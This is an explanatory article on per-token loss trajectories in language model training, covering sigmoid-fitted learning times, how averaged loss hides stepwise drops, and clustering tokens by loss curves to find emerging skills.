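# Per-token and per-example loss trajectories as signals of emerging skills in neural networks

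## Token losses, checkpoints and circuits

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a huge body of text, and an optimiser adjusts its weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to make the actual next token a little more probable. Engineers mostly monitor training through the loss averaged over a great many tokens, which falls so smoothly that people extrapolate it with simple power laws.

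The loss on a single token can stay high for thousands of steps and then drop within a short stretch. Researchers have begun to record these curves, group tokens whose curves look alike, and treat the groups as hints about which skills a model acquires and when. The interest is partly practical. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if a capability can appear after a little extra training.

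### The loss on one token, followed through training

At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log *p*(actual next token, given the preceding text)

Token loss is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm and in bits when computed with base 2. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats on every token. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, call this loss surprisal, a term from psycholinguistics, and measure it in bits.

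Because loss is logarithmic, a fall from 6 nats to 1 means that the probability of the right token rose from about 0.25% to about 37%. Even after this improvement, the model assigns a combined probability of about 63% to other tokens. The same word has a different loss in each place it occurs, because the preceding text differs. So the unit of study, usually called an example, is one token together with its context.

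Training overwrites a model's weights at every step, so researchers who want to study how the model changes must save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A token's loss trajectory is the series of losses on that token when the same text is run through successive checkpoints. Researchers usually choose text that the model never trained on, so that a fall in loss can't be due simply to the model memorising the passage. Some developers publish their checkpoints, and most outside researchers use those from Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI.

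The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change in loss. Chang and colleagues saved 222 checkpoints per training run, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 steps apart at the end. Late in such a run, a decline that took 10,000 steps can fall entirely between two checkpoints and look instantaneous. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) measured losses every 20 steps, which was feasible because their models were tiny. They expect that with larger models they would have to use fewer checkpoints, leaving less signal in each curve.

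A breakthrough is a sudden fall in loss during training. A token's learning time is the training step at the centre of its main fall in loss. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) find this step by fitting an S-shaped curve to the token's loss trajectory. The loss on some tokens rises for a while, and on others it never falls much.

### How an average hides a step

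The loss that engineers watch is the mean of the token losses. If the loss on one of *N* tokens falls by some amount, the mean falls by that amount divided by *N*.

If the losses of ten tokens each fall from 6 nats to 1, each at a different checkpoint, the mean loss also falls from 6 to 1, in ten visible steps of 0.5 nats. If 10,000 tokens do the same, spread evenly over training, each fall moves the mean by only 0.0005 nats. With 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, about 50 tokens fall between one checkpoint and the next, so the mean drops by 0.025 nats each time and the plot is a straight slope, even though each token's loss fell by 5 nats in a single jump.

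The mean loss reflects how many tokens' losses are falling at a given moment and by how much, but not which tokens they are. Rises and falls also cancel out. If the loss falls by 2 nats on 100 tokens and rises by 2 nats on another 100, the mean stays the same even though the model has changed on 200 tokens.

A step is visible in the mean loss only when the losses on a large share of tokens move together. If the loss on 500 of the 10,000 tokens fell by 5 nats at once, the mean would drop by a noticeable 0.25 nats. Something like this happens occasionally. The best-known case is the appearance of induction heads, parts of the model that continue a sequence by finding where it occurred earlier. Barez and colleagues note that even this leaves only a small bump in the overall curve. Most changes are too small to see in the mean, so a smooth stretch of the curve is not evidence that nothing happened.

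A smooth loss curve doesn't show that individual tokens improve in jumps, though, because ten thousand tokens that each improve gradually would produce the same slope as ten thousand that jump. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn in indivisible units called quanta, but concede that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler account of what language models do. Since averaging could hide steps in a smooth curve, testing for them requires examining individual loss trajectories.

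### Gradients, curvature and circuits

A trajectory records what happened to a token's loss. To connect that with the weights, researchers need derivatives.

For one example, the gradient is the list of slopes of its loss with respect to every weight in the model. An entry of −0.2 means that raising that weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.002. An optimiser averages the gradients of a batch of examples and, in the simplest case, moves the weights the opposite way. Comparing the gradients of two examples also shows how learning spills over from one to the other. If the optimiser took a small step of size η on example B alone, the loss on example A would change by roughly

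−η (*g*<sub>A</sub> · *g*<sub>B</sub>)

where *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> are the two gradients and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. When that sum is positive, practice on B lowers the loss on A. When it is near zero, practice on B leaves A about where it was. This is the link between gradients that look alike and losses that fall together, and it holds only for small steps.

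For larger steps the slope itself changes on the way. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures that change, which is to say the curvature of the loss. If the weights move by δ, then

change in loss ≈ *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ

with *g* the gradient and *H* the Hessian. The directions in which the loss curves most sharply are the eigenvectors of *H* with the largest eigenvalues. Nobody writes the whole matrix down. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for the 9-million-weight model that Kangaslahti and colleagues trained on addition it would have 81 trillion entries. Their software multiplies the Hessian by chosen vectors instead, and extracts a few of the most curved directions that way.

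Unlike loss, a circuit is internal to the model. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's computational graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads (units that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones), or patterns of activity that stand for a concept. The edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit in this sense describes the mechanism inside the model that produces a particular behaviour. Recording a loss trajectory involves no intervention on the model, but researchers usually test a proposed circuit by intervening. They switch a head off and see whether the behaviour suffers, or they check whether the chosen components alone can reproduce it.

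### Dating an event and locating it

Loss trajectories are useful for dating changes in a network during training. If a token's loss collapses between steps 3,000 and 3,200, something that matters for that prediction changed in those 200 steps. But the loss is a single number computed from the whole network's output, so it doesn't show which layer produced the drop.

A gradient has an entry for every weight, so it can point to a location in the network. Michaud and colleagues group tokens by their gradients, reasoning that two predictions which use the same internal module should have similar gradients on that module's weights. They acknowledge that this proxy is crude. A large gradient at a weight shows that changing the weight would alter the loss, but not that the weight takes part in a particular computation. A gradient from a finished model also doesn't show when a computation emerged.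 Repeating the measurement at many checkpoints would help date it, but each token's gradient contains millions of numbers even in a very small model. TracIn, a method described by Barez and colleagues, adds up the products of two examples' gradients over a series of checkpoints to estimate how much a training example influenced a later prediction and at which point in training.

Another approach ignores individual examples and measures the whole model. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) computes 14 summary statistics from the weights at each checkpoint, including the average size of the weights and the spread of each weight matrix's singular values. A statistical model then sorts the checkpoints into a few phases, or latent states. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same method to language models that were given their training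 data in different orders. These measurements can show when the network as a whole changed, but not which tokens it got better at predicting or which components were involved.

Kangaslahti and colleagues try to identify both when a skill emerges and where in the network it does so, by splitting each token's loss trajectory into parts that belong to different directions of movement in weight space. But a direction usually involves many weights, so the location is less specific than a named attention head.

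### Sorting curves into groups

A million trajectories are too many to inspect by eye, so researchers use clustering algorithms, which group similar items without predefined groups. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until little changes. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) describes a method that builds a network of pairwise similarities, uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from that network as new coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates. HDBSCAN finds regions where items are densely packed, allows those regions to differ in density, and leaves outlying items ungrouped.

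The choice of clustering algorithm may matter less than the choice of input. Suppose that at four checkpoints token A has losses 6, 6, 1, 1, token B has 10, 10, 5, 5, and token C has 6, 1, 1, 1. In Euclidean distance, A is 5 from C and 8 from B, so an algorithm working on raw losses pairs A with C, though their losses fell at different times. If the input is instead the change in loss from one checkpoint to the next, A and B are identical and C is far from both. Kangaslahti and colleagues list both options, along with the size of each change regardless of sign. Changes are the better input for finding which tokens' losses fell together, but not for finding which tokens end up easy.

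### From a shared drop to a circuit

Suppose now that a cluster comes back with 200 tokens in it, nearly all of them closing brackets, and that their losses dropped together around step 3,000. It's tempting to conclude that a bracket-matching circuit formed around step 3,000. Most of the work on loss trajectories leans on some version of that conclusion, and it takes three steps to reach:

1. Examples whose loss changes together share a skill.
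2. The skill has a mechanism inside the model.
3. The mechanism formed at the time when the loss changed.

Kangaslahti and colleagues explicitly assume a somewhat stricter version of the first step, which requires similar timing along the same direction in weight space. The trajectories alone can't confirm this assumption.

Tokens can have similar loss trajectories without sharing a skill. A model might, by coincidence, learn to close brackets and to capitalise the names of months during the same few hundred steps, and a clustering algorithm would merge the two. Frequency in the training data is a more systematic problem. If two kinds of token are equally common, the model gets equal practice on both and may learn them at about the same time, whether or not they have anything else in common, so an apparent skill could reflect little more than how common the tokens are. Many tokens also require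 several skills. Predicting a closing bracket inside a French quotation may require both bracket matching and some French, in which case its trajectory has two drops or one blurred slope and matches neither group, so clustering can also separate tokens that share a skill.

"Closing brackets" is a label that a researcher put on a list of tokens, and it may not correspond to a single mechanism in the model. The model might handle brackets in computer code and brackets in prose by unrelated means, or dozens of components might each contribute a little, with no compact circuit. Michaud and colleagues offer their clusters as examples of skills for others to study, and do not claim to explain how the model performs them.

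A mechanism can form before it shows in the model's outputs, for instance because an older, cruder mechanism still dominates the prediction. The delay can also come from the readout, the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, because training has to shape that too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Read Out* that early in training, a date taken from outputs may mark when the readout caught up with information already present inside the model. Circuits can also keep changing after the loss has settled. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that attention heads continue to join and leave a circuit after it first appears, so the heads found in the finished model may not be the ones that were active when the loss fell.

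## When single tokens are learned: a million loss curves from large pretraining runs

Two early studies found that the loss on many tokens does not fall with the average. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked tokens through the training of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) and classified the trend as falling, rising or flat. Only about 60% of tokens matched one of these categories. For some tokens, perplexity rose steadily in a 1.3-billion-parameter model but rose and then fell in the larger models.

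In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) classified the loss trajectories of about 320,000 tokens while training the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. The loss stayed low on 51% of tokens, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. Because TinyLlama had already been pretrained, these shares describe a late stage of training rather than a run from scratch.

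Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, went further and tried to date the fall in each token's loss. They wanted to explain why the mean loss falls as a power law,

*L*(*a*) = *k a*<sup>−α</sup> + *E*

where *a* is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, and *E* is a floor that remains however large *a* becomes. The shape could come from the optimiser, whatever the text. It could also come from single tokens, if each token's loss falls as a power law of its own. Wang and colleagues argue instead that each token's loss drops at its own moment, with many tokens dropping early and ever fewer late.

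Their evidence comes from more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. For the analysis over training steps, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics and code. In the main text they describe this model as dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, but in an appendix they write that the main runs used mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They have published a million of the token loss trajectories.

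### One token, one step

The S-shaped curve that Wang and colleagues fit to each token's loss is a sigmoid, level before and after a single fall:

loss(*a*) ≈ *ℓ*<sub>post</sub> + Δ [1 − σ(λ(*a* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

- τ is the learning time, at the centre of the fall.
- Δ is the size of the fall.
- λ is the sharpness. The larger it is, the fewer steps the fall takes.
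- *ℓ*<sub>post</sub> is the loss after the fall, so the loss before it is *ℓ*<sub>post</sub> + Δ.

Take a token whose loss ends at 0.5 nats after a drop of 4 nats, with a sharpness of 0.01 per step and a learning time of 5,000:

| Step | Loss (nats) | Probability of the right token | Fall in loss per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% | almost 0 |
| 4,780 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 0.0036 |
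| 5,000 | 2.5 | 8.2% | 0.01 |
| 5,220 | 0.9 | 41% | 0.0036 |
| 6,000 | 0.5 | 61% | almost 0 |

The loss falls fastest at the centre, at a rate of Δλ/4, or 0.01 nats per step. The middle 80% of the drop takes (2 ln 9)/λ steps, or about 440. At the learning time, the model still gives the right token a probability of only 8%, so "learned" overstates how well the model predicts the token at that point.

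Most real drops are much smaller than this one. Wang and colleagues' median Δ on real text is 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3. Their median sharpness is 0.313, but the table gives no unit. If the unit were one training step, the middle 80% of a typical drop would take 14 steps, which is implausibly quick, so they presumably rescaled the time axis. These medians therefore don't show how sudden a typical drop is.

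The loss on some tokens rises during training, and the fitting procedure allows for this by letting Δ be negative. Wang and colleagues also keep a separate category for tokens that the model never learns. Tokens with flat loss are harder to deal with, because fitting a sigmoid to a flat, noisy curve still produces a learning time, which may reflect only a fluctuation. Lin and colleagues found that the loss on 62% of tokens began and ended at about the same level, and many of those losses fluctuated throughout training.

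### Adding up the pulses

The rate at which a token's loss falls is close to zero for most of training and forms a hump around the learning time. Wang and colleagues call this hump the learning pulse:

pulse(*a*) = (Δλ/4) sech²(λ(*a* − τ)/2)

Here sech is the hyperbolic secant, and its square is a bell-shaped curve. For the token in the table, the pulse peaks at 0.01 nats per step, and the area under it equals the total drop in loss, 4 nats.

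The learning-time spectrum, *p*(τ), is a histogram of learning times, showing the share of tokens whose main change in loss is centred on each step. It counts every token once, regardless of how much its loss changed or in which direction. In the run with 300 billion tokens, the spectrum has a long tail and roughly follows a power law.

To separate the timing of the drops from their shape, Wang and colleagues slide all the pulses so that their centres coincide, and average them into one standard pulse, *g*. If every token had this pulse, the mean loss would fall at the rate

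−d*L*/d*a* ≈ ∫ *p*(τ) *g*(*a* − τ) dτ

This is a convolution, which places a copy of the standard pulse at every token's learning time and adds up the heights. Suppose a validation set has a million tokens, each token's loss drops by 0.8 nats, and 40 tokens have their learning time at each step around step 5,000. The mean loss then falls by 40 × 0.8 / 1,000,000, or 0.000032 nats per step. If only 4 tokens per step have their learning time around step 50,000, the mean falls a tenth as fast there. As long as the pulse is narrow, its exact shape hardly matters, and the slope of the mean loss follows the spectrum.

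Wang and colleagues repeat the analysis with the amount of data or the model size on the horizontal axis. In one set of 50 runs they vary the data from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens, and in another they train 60 models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. A token's "learning time" is then the amount of data, or the model size, at which its loss falls. The spectrum again has a long tail, and the reconstruction closely follows the measured slope.

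The clearest figures for fit come from a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. Across four combinations of training data and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), the reconstruction accounts for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope of the validation loss. The standard pulse also looks much the same in seven kinds of text, from web pages to code. In each, its cosine similarity to the overall average is at least 0.999, where 1 means an identical shape. However, cosine similarity can be high even when shapes differ noticeably. Two Gaussian curves would still score about 0.96 if one were 50% wider than the other.

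A good reconstruction is weaker evidence for steps than it looks. The slope of a mean is always the mean of the slopes, so the reconstruction tests only whether one standard pulse can replace all the different ones. It can if the size and sharpness of the drops don't vary much with learning time. But if every token's loss had fallen along the same broad sigmoid over the whole run, all the learning times would coincide and the reconstruction would be perfect without any sudden drops, so the evidence for steps has to come from the individual curves.

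Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled test on arithmetic problems modulo 23, with expressions of length 1 to 10. They counted the loss only on the final answer, so each problem supplied one token. As the theory requires, the loss on these tokens started near 3.1 nats (the loss from guessing evenly among 23 answers), dropped within a limited stretch of training and ended close to zero. It dropped first for short expressions. When all lengths were equally common in training, the mean loss fell almost in a straight line rather than as a power law. The shape of the average curve therefore depended on the mix of difficulties, at least in this task.

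Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation of the power law that doesn't involve such a mix. They attribute it to the combination of the logarithmic loss and the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. They find that when the correct distribution is sharply peaked, these two are enough to make both loss and gradients shrink as power laws, with the loss falling over training time at an exponent of 1/3. The nearly straight line in the arithmetic runs is some evidence against this being the complete explanation. However, many of the longer expressions were still hard for the model when those runs ended, so a slow tail may not have had time to appear.

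### Does each token have just one step?

A sigmoid can capture only one main change. Suppose a token's loss falls from 9 nats to 6 at step 1,000, and from 6 to 1 at step 20,000. The best single sigmoid will probably fit the second drop, and the first will be missing from the spectrum. If the two drops are the same size, the fit may be a broad slope between them, which puts the learning time at a step where the loss was flat.

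There is good reason to expect a token's loss to drop several times. Chang and colleagues compared the predictions of language models with those of *n*-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. Around step 1,000, the language models' predictions were closest to those based on counts of single words, then pairs, then triples, and so on up to sequences of five. The loss on "York" after "New" could fall once when the model learns how common "York" is, and again when it learns the pair. Michaud and colleagues call tokens that depend on several quanta polygenic. Wang and colleagues themselves assume in an appendix that a token becomes easy only after the model has learned every regularity the token depends on. A single learning time would then record, at best, when the model learned the last of these regularities.

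They say they use the sigmoid to extract the dominant event from a noisy curve, and they don't claim that losses follow it exactly. Chang and colleagues used a generalised additive model instead of a sigmoid, because curves for single tokens have both peaks and dips. Their model is a smoothed curve with 25 straight segments. It keeps several drops and rises visible, but gives no single obvious date for when a token was learned.

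The published fits don't settle whether a single step describes most tokens well. Wang and colleagues show that the average of many sigmoids matches the average loss, but errors on individual tokens can cancel in an average. They also display 50 individual fits that do look like steps, but they picked those tokens for their strong signal. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports that token trajectories in OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, are noisy and varied, with no obvious common form, and that power laws describe a substantial fraction of them well. This is close to the explanation that Wang and colleagues reject. In both studies, the average is more regular than the individual trajectories. A fair way to decide between the two descriptions would be to fit a sigmoid and a power law to every token and compare their errors on checkpoints left out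 of the fit, which the million public trajectories make possible.

### Choosing text the model is about to learn

If learning times are meaningful, they should help in choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They then scored each text sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They restarted training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

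A second version adjusted the mix continually after the first 1,000 steps of a run on 5 billion tokens, and reached a given loss about 1.12 times as fast. The team fitted a power law, rather than sigmoids, to each sample's loss and favoured the samples with the largest predicted improvement. Because a sample's loss averages over many tokens, it can follow a power law even if the loss of single tokens drops suddenly. But since the gain is about the same size as the first version's, the benefit seems to come from choosing text on which the model is about to improve, whether single tokens improve in jumps or gradually.

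On the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues resumed training at three points and moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from problems the model had learned early to those it was due to learn next. The model then reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain at the latest restart. The pulses kept about the same height but came earlier. Randomizing the answers to some problems the model hadn't yet learned, up to 5% of the data, made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps. So at a given stage, the model learned no more from problems far beyond its reach than from noise.

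### The same token in run after run

A token's learning time would be of little use if it changed with the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Wang and colleagues compare three runs with different seeds. On the example tokens they show, the loss falls at nearly the same time and along a similar curve in every run.

Chang and colleagues trained five models of 124 million parameters from different seeds, each with its own shuffle of the data, and followed the same million tokens in all five. Their equivalent of learning time, "age of acquisition", is the logarithm of the training step at which a token's smoothed loss first gets halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum. Between runs, these ages correlate at 0.84. A token's curve in one run is typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves are. But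 about 700 of the million tokens still match more closely, so grouping tokens by their curves requires caution.

The broad order of learning also stayed similar when the training mix changed. In the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues trained one model on an equal mix of lengths and another mostly on short expressions. The orders in which the two models learned the same 5,955 problems correlate at 0.87. They agree less closely for problems learned late, so Wang and colleagues treat a learning time from one run as a rough guide to order rather than an exact property of an example.

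Xia and colleagues found that trajectories from OPT models of different sizes largely overlap when plotted against overall validation perplexity instead of training compute. Large models seem to make much the same predictions as small ones before improving further.

Chang and colleagues argue that a sudden change that recurs across shuffled runs can't be due to the particular text the model saw at that step. They infer that the model must learn some things before it can learn others. That is plausible, but the loss on a rare word might fall late in each run without any such dependency, because the model needs to see the word a certain number of times.

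### How much of the timing is word frequency

When Chang and colleagues predicted a token's age of acquisition from simple properties of the text, the logarithm of the token's frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation. Adding the token's probability given the previous four tokens raised that by only 0.1 percentage points, and all six predictors together accounted for 78%.

Part of this comes from how they define age of acquisition. With a vocabulary of 50,000, random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits. A token that makes up 1% of all text has a loss of 6.6 bits once the model has learned how common it is. If its loss eventually reaches 2 bits, the halfway mark is 8.8, which the model passes before it has learned anything about context. For common tokens, then, the measure mostly shows when the model learns their frequencies. Wang and colleagues place learning time at the centre of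 the main fall in loss, which could come later, so the 76% doesn't directly apply to their measure.

The loss curves show the same tendency, though. On average, tokens are learned earlier the more common they are, and later the more context they need, measured by how many preceding tokens the model must see to recover 90% of its full performance. Tokens from books, papers and general web text come first on average, mathematics falls in the middle, and explicit reasoning, question answering and code come late. These are separate comparisons of averages, so they don't show whether code comes late because it needs long contexts, because its tokens are rare, or because it calls for skills that take time to form.

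Chang and colleagues ran their regression on ages averaged over five runs. Single runs correlate at 0.84, so the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.96. Text features, including frequency, explain 78% of the variation, which leaves roughly 18% that is repeatable but unexplained. Any timing that reflects particular skills has to fall within that 18%, some of which may exist only because the regression was linear.

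Rises in a token's loss look like a more promising sign of change inside the model than the main fall. Chang and colleagues measured how much the loss on each token goes back up during training, which they call forgettability. Frequency explains just 8% of the variation in forgettability, and all six predictors together explain 27%, yet forgettability correlates at 0.79 between runs. One of their examples is the token "lane" after a passage about the software tool fastlane that breaks off at "fast". The loss curves for tokens like this have similar peaks and dips in all five runs. Among 269 tokens with high forgettability and a low final loss, 92% show a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits from which the model later recovers. If the model simply needed to see a rare word more often, the loss wouldn't rise and recover like this. Fitting one sigmoid to each token's curve would smooth over most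 of this pattern.

An early age of acquisition can also be spurious. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very improbable in context but had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. For 96% of them, the model never did more than 5% better than guessing. The loss dipped slightly near the start of training, when the model was learning word frequencies, and the procedure recorded that dip as the moment of learning.

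### From tokens to tasks

Frequency is less of an obstacle when researchers test for a named ability instead of a token. For *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, or naming a country's capital. Of these, 38 combine simpler operations, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. They ran the tasks on checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. They predicted that models would learn these abilities in a shared order, which they call the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis.

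Models learned the tasks in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the model families trained on different data. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and, last, harder reasoning. The resolution is coarse, with about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Liu and colleagues also ranked all the tasks a model never mastered as tied for last, so tasks that were too hard for both models in a pair count towards their agreement.

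The result depends heavily on how learning is defined. When the authors dated a task by the moment a model reached half of its own best score, the mean correlation dropped to 0.53. They suspect that a weak model can reach half of a poor score early without being good at the task. This matters for token curves because the learning time of Wang and colleagues and the age of acquisition of Chang and colleagues are also relative, each marking the point halfway down a token's own fall in loss. Chang's 0.84 comes from five copies of one model trained on one corpus, so relative dates for tokens may not agree as well between models of different families. An absolute mark, such as the first checkpoint at which the right token gets a probability of 50%, might be more consistent across families, though many tokens would never reach it.

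Liu and colleagues also checked whether compound tasks emerge after their components. In 54 of 76 cases, the compound task emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. All 3 of those involved taking the first letter of a phrase. A model can evidently pass some compound tests without first passing the tests for the components.

Their last experiment relates when a model learns a task to how it represents that task internally. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state, or the output of a few influential attention heads, over prompts that the model answered correctly. The resulting list of numbers is called a function vector. They then predicted the whole accuracy curve of a compound task from the curves of tasks with similar function vectors, without using any of its own test results. Averaged over 26 compound tasks, the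 predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. So tasks with similar function vectors also tend to improve together. However, many of the compound tasks are closely related, such as translating from French and translating from Spanish, each followed by the same change of case. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error rose by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that much of the success came from the closely related compound tasks.

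## Grouping examples by the shape of their loss curves

Clustering tokens by their loss curves uses each token's whole trajectory and doesn't require anyone to name the skills in advance. A learning time reduces that trajectory to a single number, which omits rises and recoveries and is the same for a sudden fall and a slow one centred on the same step.

### From saved losses to groups

The researcher chooses a set of examples and records their losses in a table with one row per example and one column per checkpoint. Each row is then a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per checkpoint.

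The choice of checkpoints affects the grouping, because the distance between two examples' loss vectors does not depend on how many training steps separate the checkpoints. If half of the checkpoints come from the first 5% of training, half of the entries in every vector describe that early period.

The next choice is how to scale the curves. The table below shows four examples at five checkpoints. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so for A and D it is √(0² + 1² + 3² + 1.5² + 0²) = 3.5. Subtracting a curve's lowest loss from every entry, then dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest losses, rescales the curve to run from 1 to 0.

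| Example | Losses | Rescaled | Distance from A, raw | Distance from A, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | – | – |
| B | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 8, 7, 5, 3.5, 2 | 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 3.5 | 0.58 |

A and D, whose loss falls gradually, both start at 8 and end at 2, so D is A's nearest neighbour on the raw losses. B is further from A even though its loss drops at the same checkpoint. After rescaling, the curves for A and B are identical. The scale therefore determines whether the clusters mostly reflect how high the losses are or when they fall.

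On either scale, D is equally far from A and C, and closer to both than they are to each other. A clustering algorithm can therefore group a gradual curve with sudden ones, and this won't be visible in the group's average curve.

Rescaling also magnifies noise. If the losses on a token are 2.03, 2.05, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.00, the model has learned essentially nothing about predicting it, but the rescaled curve is 0.6, 1, 0, 0.2, 0. That curve is 0.45 from A, which makes it closer to A than D is. Since the loss on many tokens barely changes, it makes sense to remove those tokens before rescaling.

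Comparing the changes in loss between checkpoints has a different drawback. The distance between A and C is then 8.5, and it would still be 8.5 if C's loss fell ten checkpoints later, so nearly simultaneous drops count as no more alike than drops far apart in time. With rescaled losses, by contrast, the distance between two sudden drops grows with the square root of the number of checkpoints between them.

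K-means or another clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups. The researcher then reads the examples nearest the centre of each group and labels the group. Because people easily see themes in lists, the researcher needs to check each label on examples that weren't used to choose it.

### A test with known answers

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the skills behind each token, so clusters of its tokens can't be checked against known skills. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tried the method on artificial puzzles whose skills were known.

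The puzzles, called LEGO, define five variables that form a chain. The first variable is 0 or 1, and each of the others either copies or reverses the one before it. For example, if *r* is 1, *y* is the opposite of *r*, and *b* is the opposite of *y*, then *b* is 1. The model sees these definitions in scrambled order and has to give the value of one variable. Chen and colleagues treat each position in the chain as a skill, so a question about *b*, the third variable, tests skill 3.

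They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, ten times for 6,000 steps each, using a new random mixture of the five skills for each run. At 120 checkpoints per run, they measured the loss on 500 validation puzzles, 100 for each skill. This gave each puzzle a vector of 1,200 losses, and they used k-means to sort the vectors into five groups. For comparison, they also clustered the puzzles by their embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent text.

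| Input to k-means | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Losses from ten runs | 61.0% |
| Last-token embedding, model trained on the puzzles | 38.4% |
| Average token embedding, pretrained model | 25.2% |
| Last-token embedding, pretrained model | 24.8% |
| Embedding from Sentence-BERT, a separate model for comparing sentences | 23.9% |

With five equal groups, the chance score is probably about 24% rather than 20%. Scoring a clustering requires matching each group to a skill, and choosing the best of the 120 possible matchings would raise the score of even random groups. The last three methods therefore did little better than chance.

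Grouping the puzzles by their losses was 61% accurate, which left about 195 of the 500 in the wrong group. Recognising the easiest skill can't alone explain this accuracy, because a method that recognised every skill 1 puzzle and sorted the rest at random would score about 43%.

Some of the clustering errors may come from the labels. The researchers defined each skill by its position in the chain, but the model's learning doesn't follow those positions neatly. Training on skills 2 and 4 together left a lower loss on skill 4 than training on skill 4 alone, while adding skill 3, the step immediately before, made hardly any difference. If the model uses the same mechanism for two positions, a clustering that merges them describes the model accurately, even though the labels count it as an error.

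### Why the mixture varied

Chen and colleagues' other experiments show how little a single run can reveal. In one, they trained the model on five skills mixed in the fixed proportions 1:1:1:3:5. After 6,000 steps, the average loss was zero on skill 1 and between 0.667 and 0.688 nats on the other four, close to the 0.693 that results from guessing between two answers. The model had learned one skill and was still almost guessing on the rest, so a clustering algorithm would have had very little in their loss curves to separate those four by.

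Changing the mixture of training data can separate skills that look identical in one run. Suppose that examples of skills P and Q have the same loss curve when the two are equally common. Repeating that run won't help, because the squared distance between the curves, summed over runs, stays at zero. If P is four times as common as Q in another run, the loss on P will probably fall first, and reversing the proportions will probably reverse the order. Examples of P then share a pattern of early and late falls across runs that examples of Q lack.

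A skill's loss curve also depends on how much the model trains on the skill's prerequisites. When the training mixture had equal parts of skills 1, 2 and 3, the loss on skill 3 reached 0.01 in 35.9% fewer steps than when the model trained on skill 3 alone.

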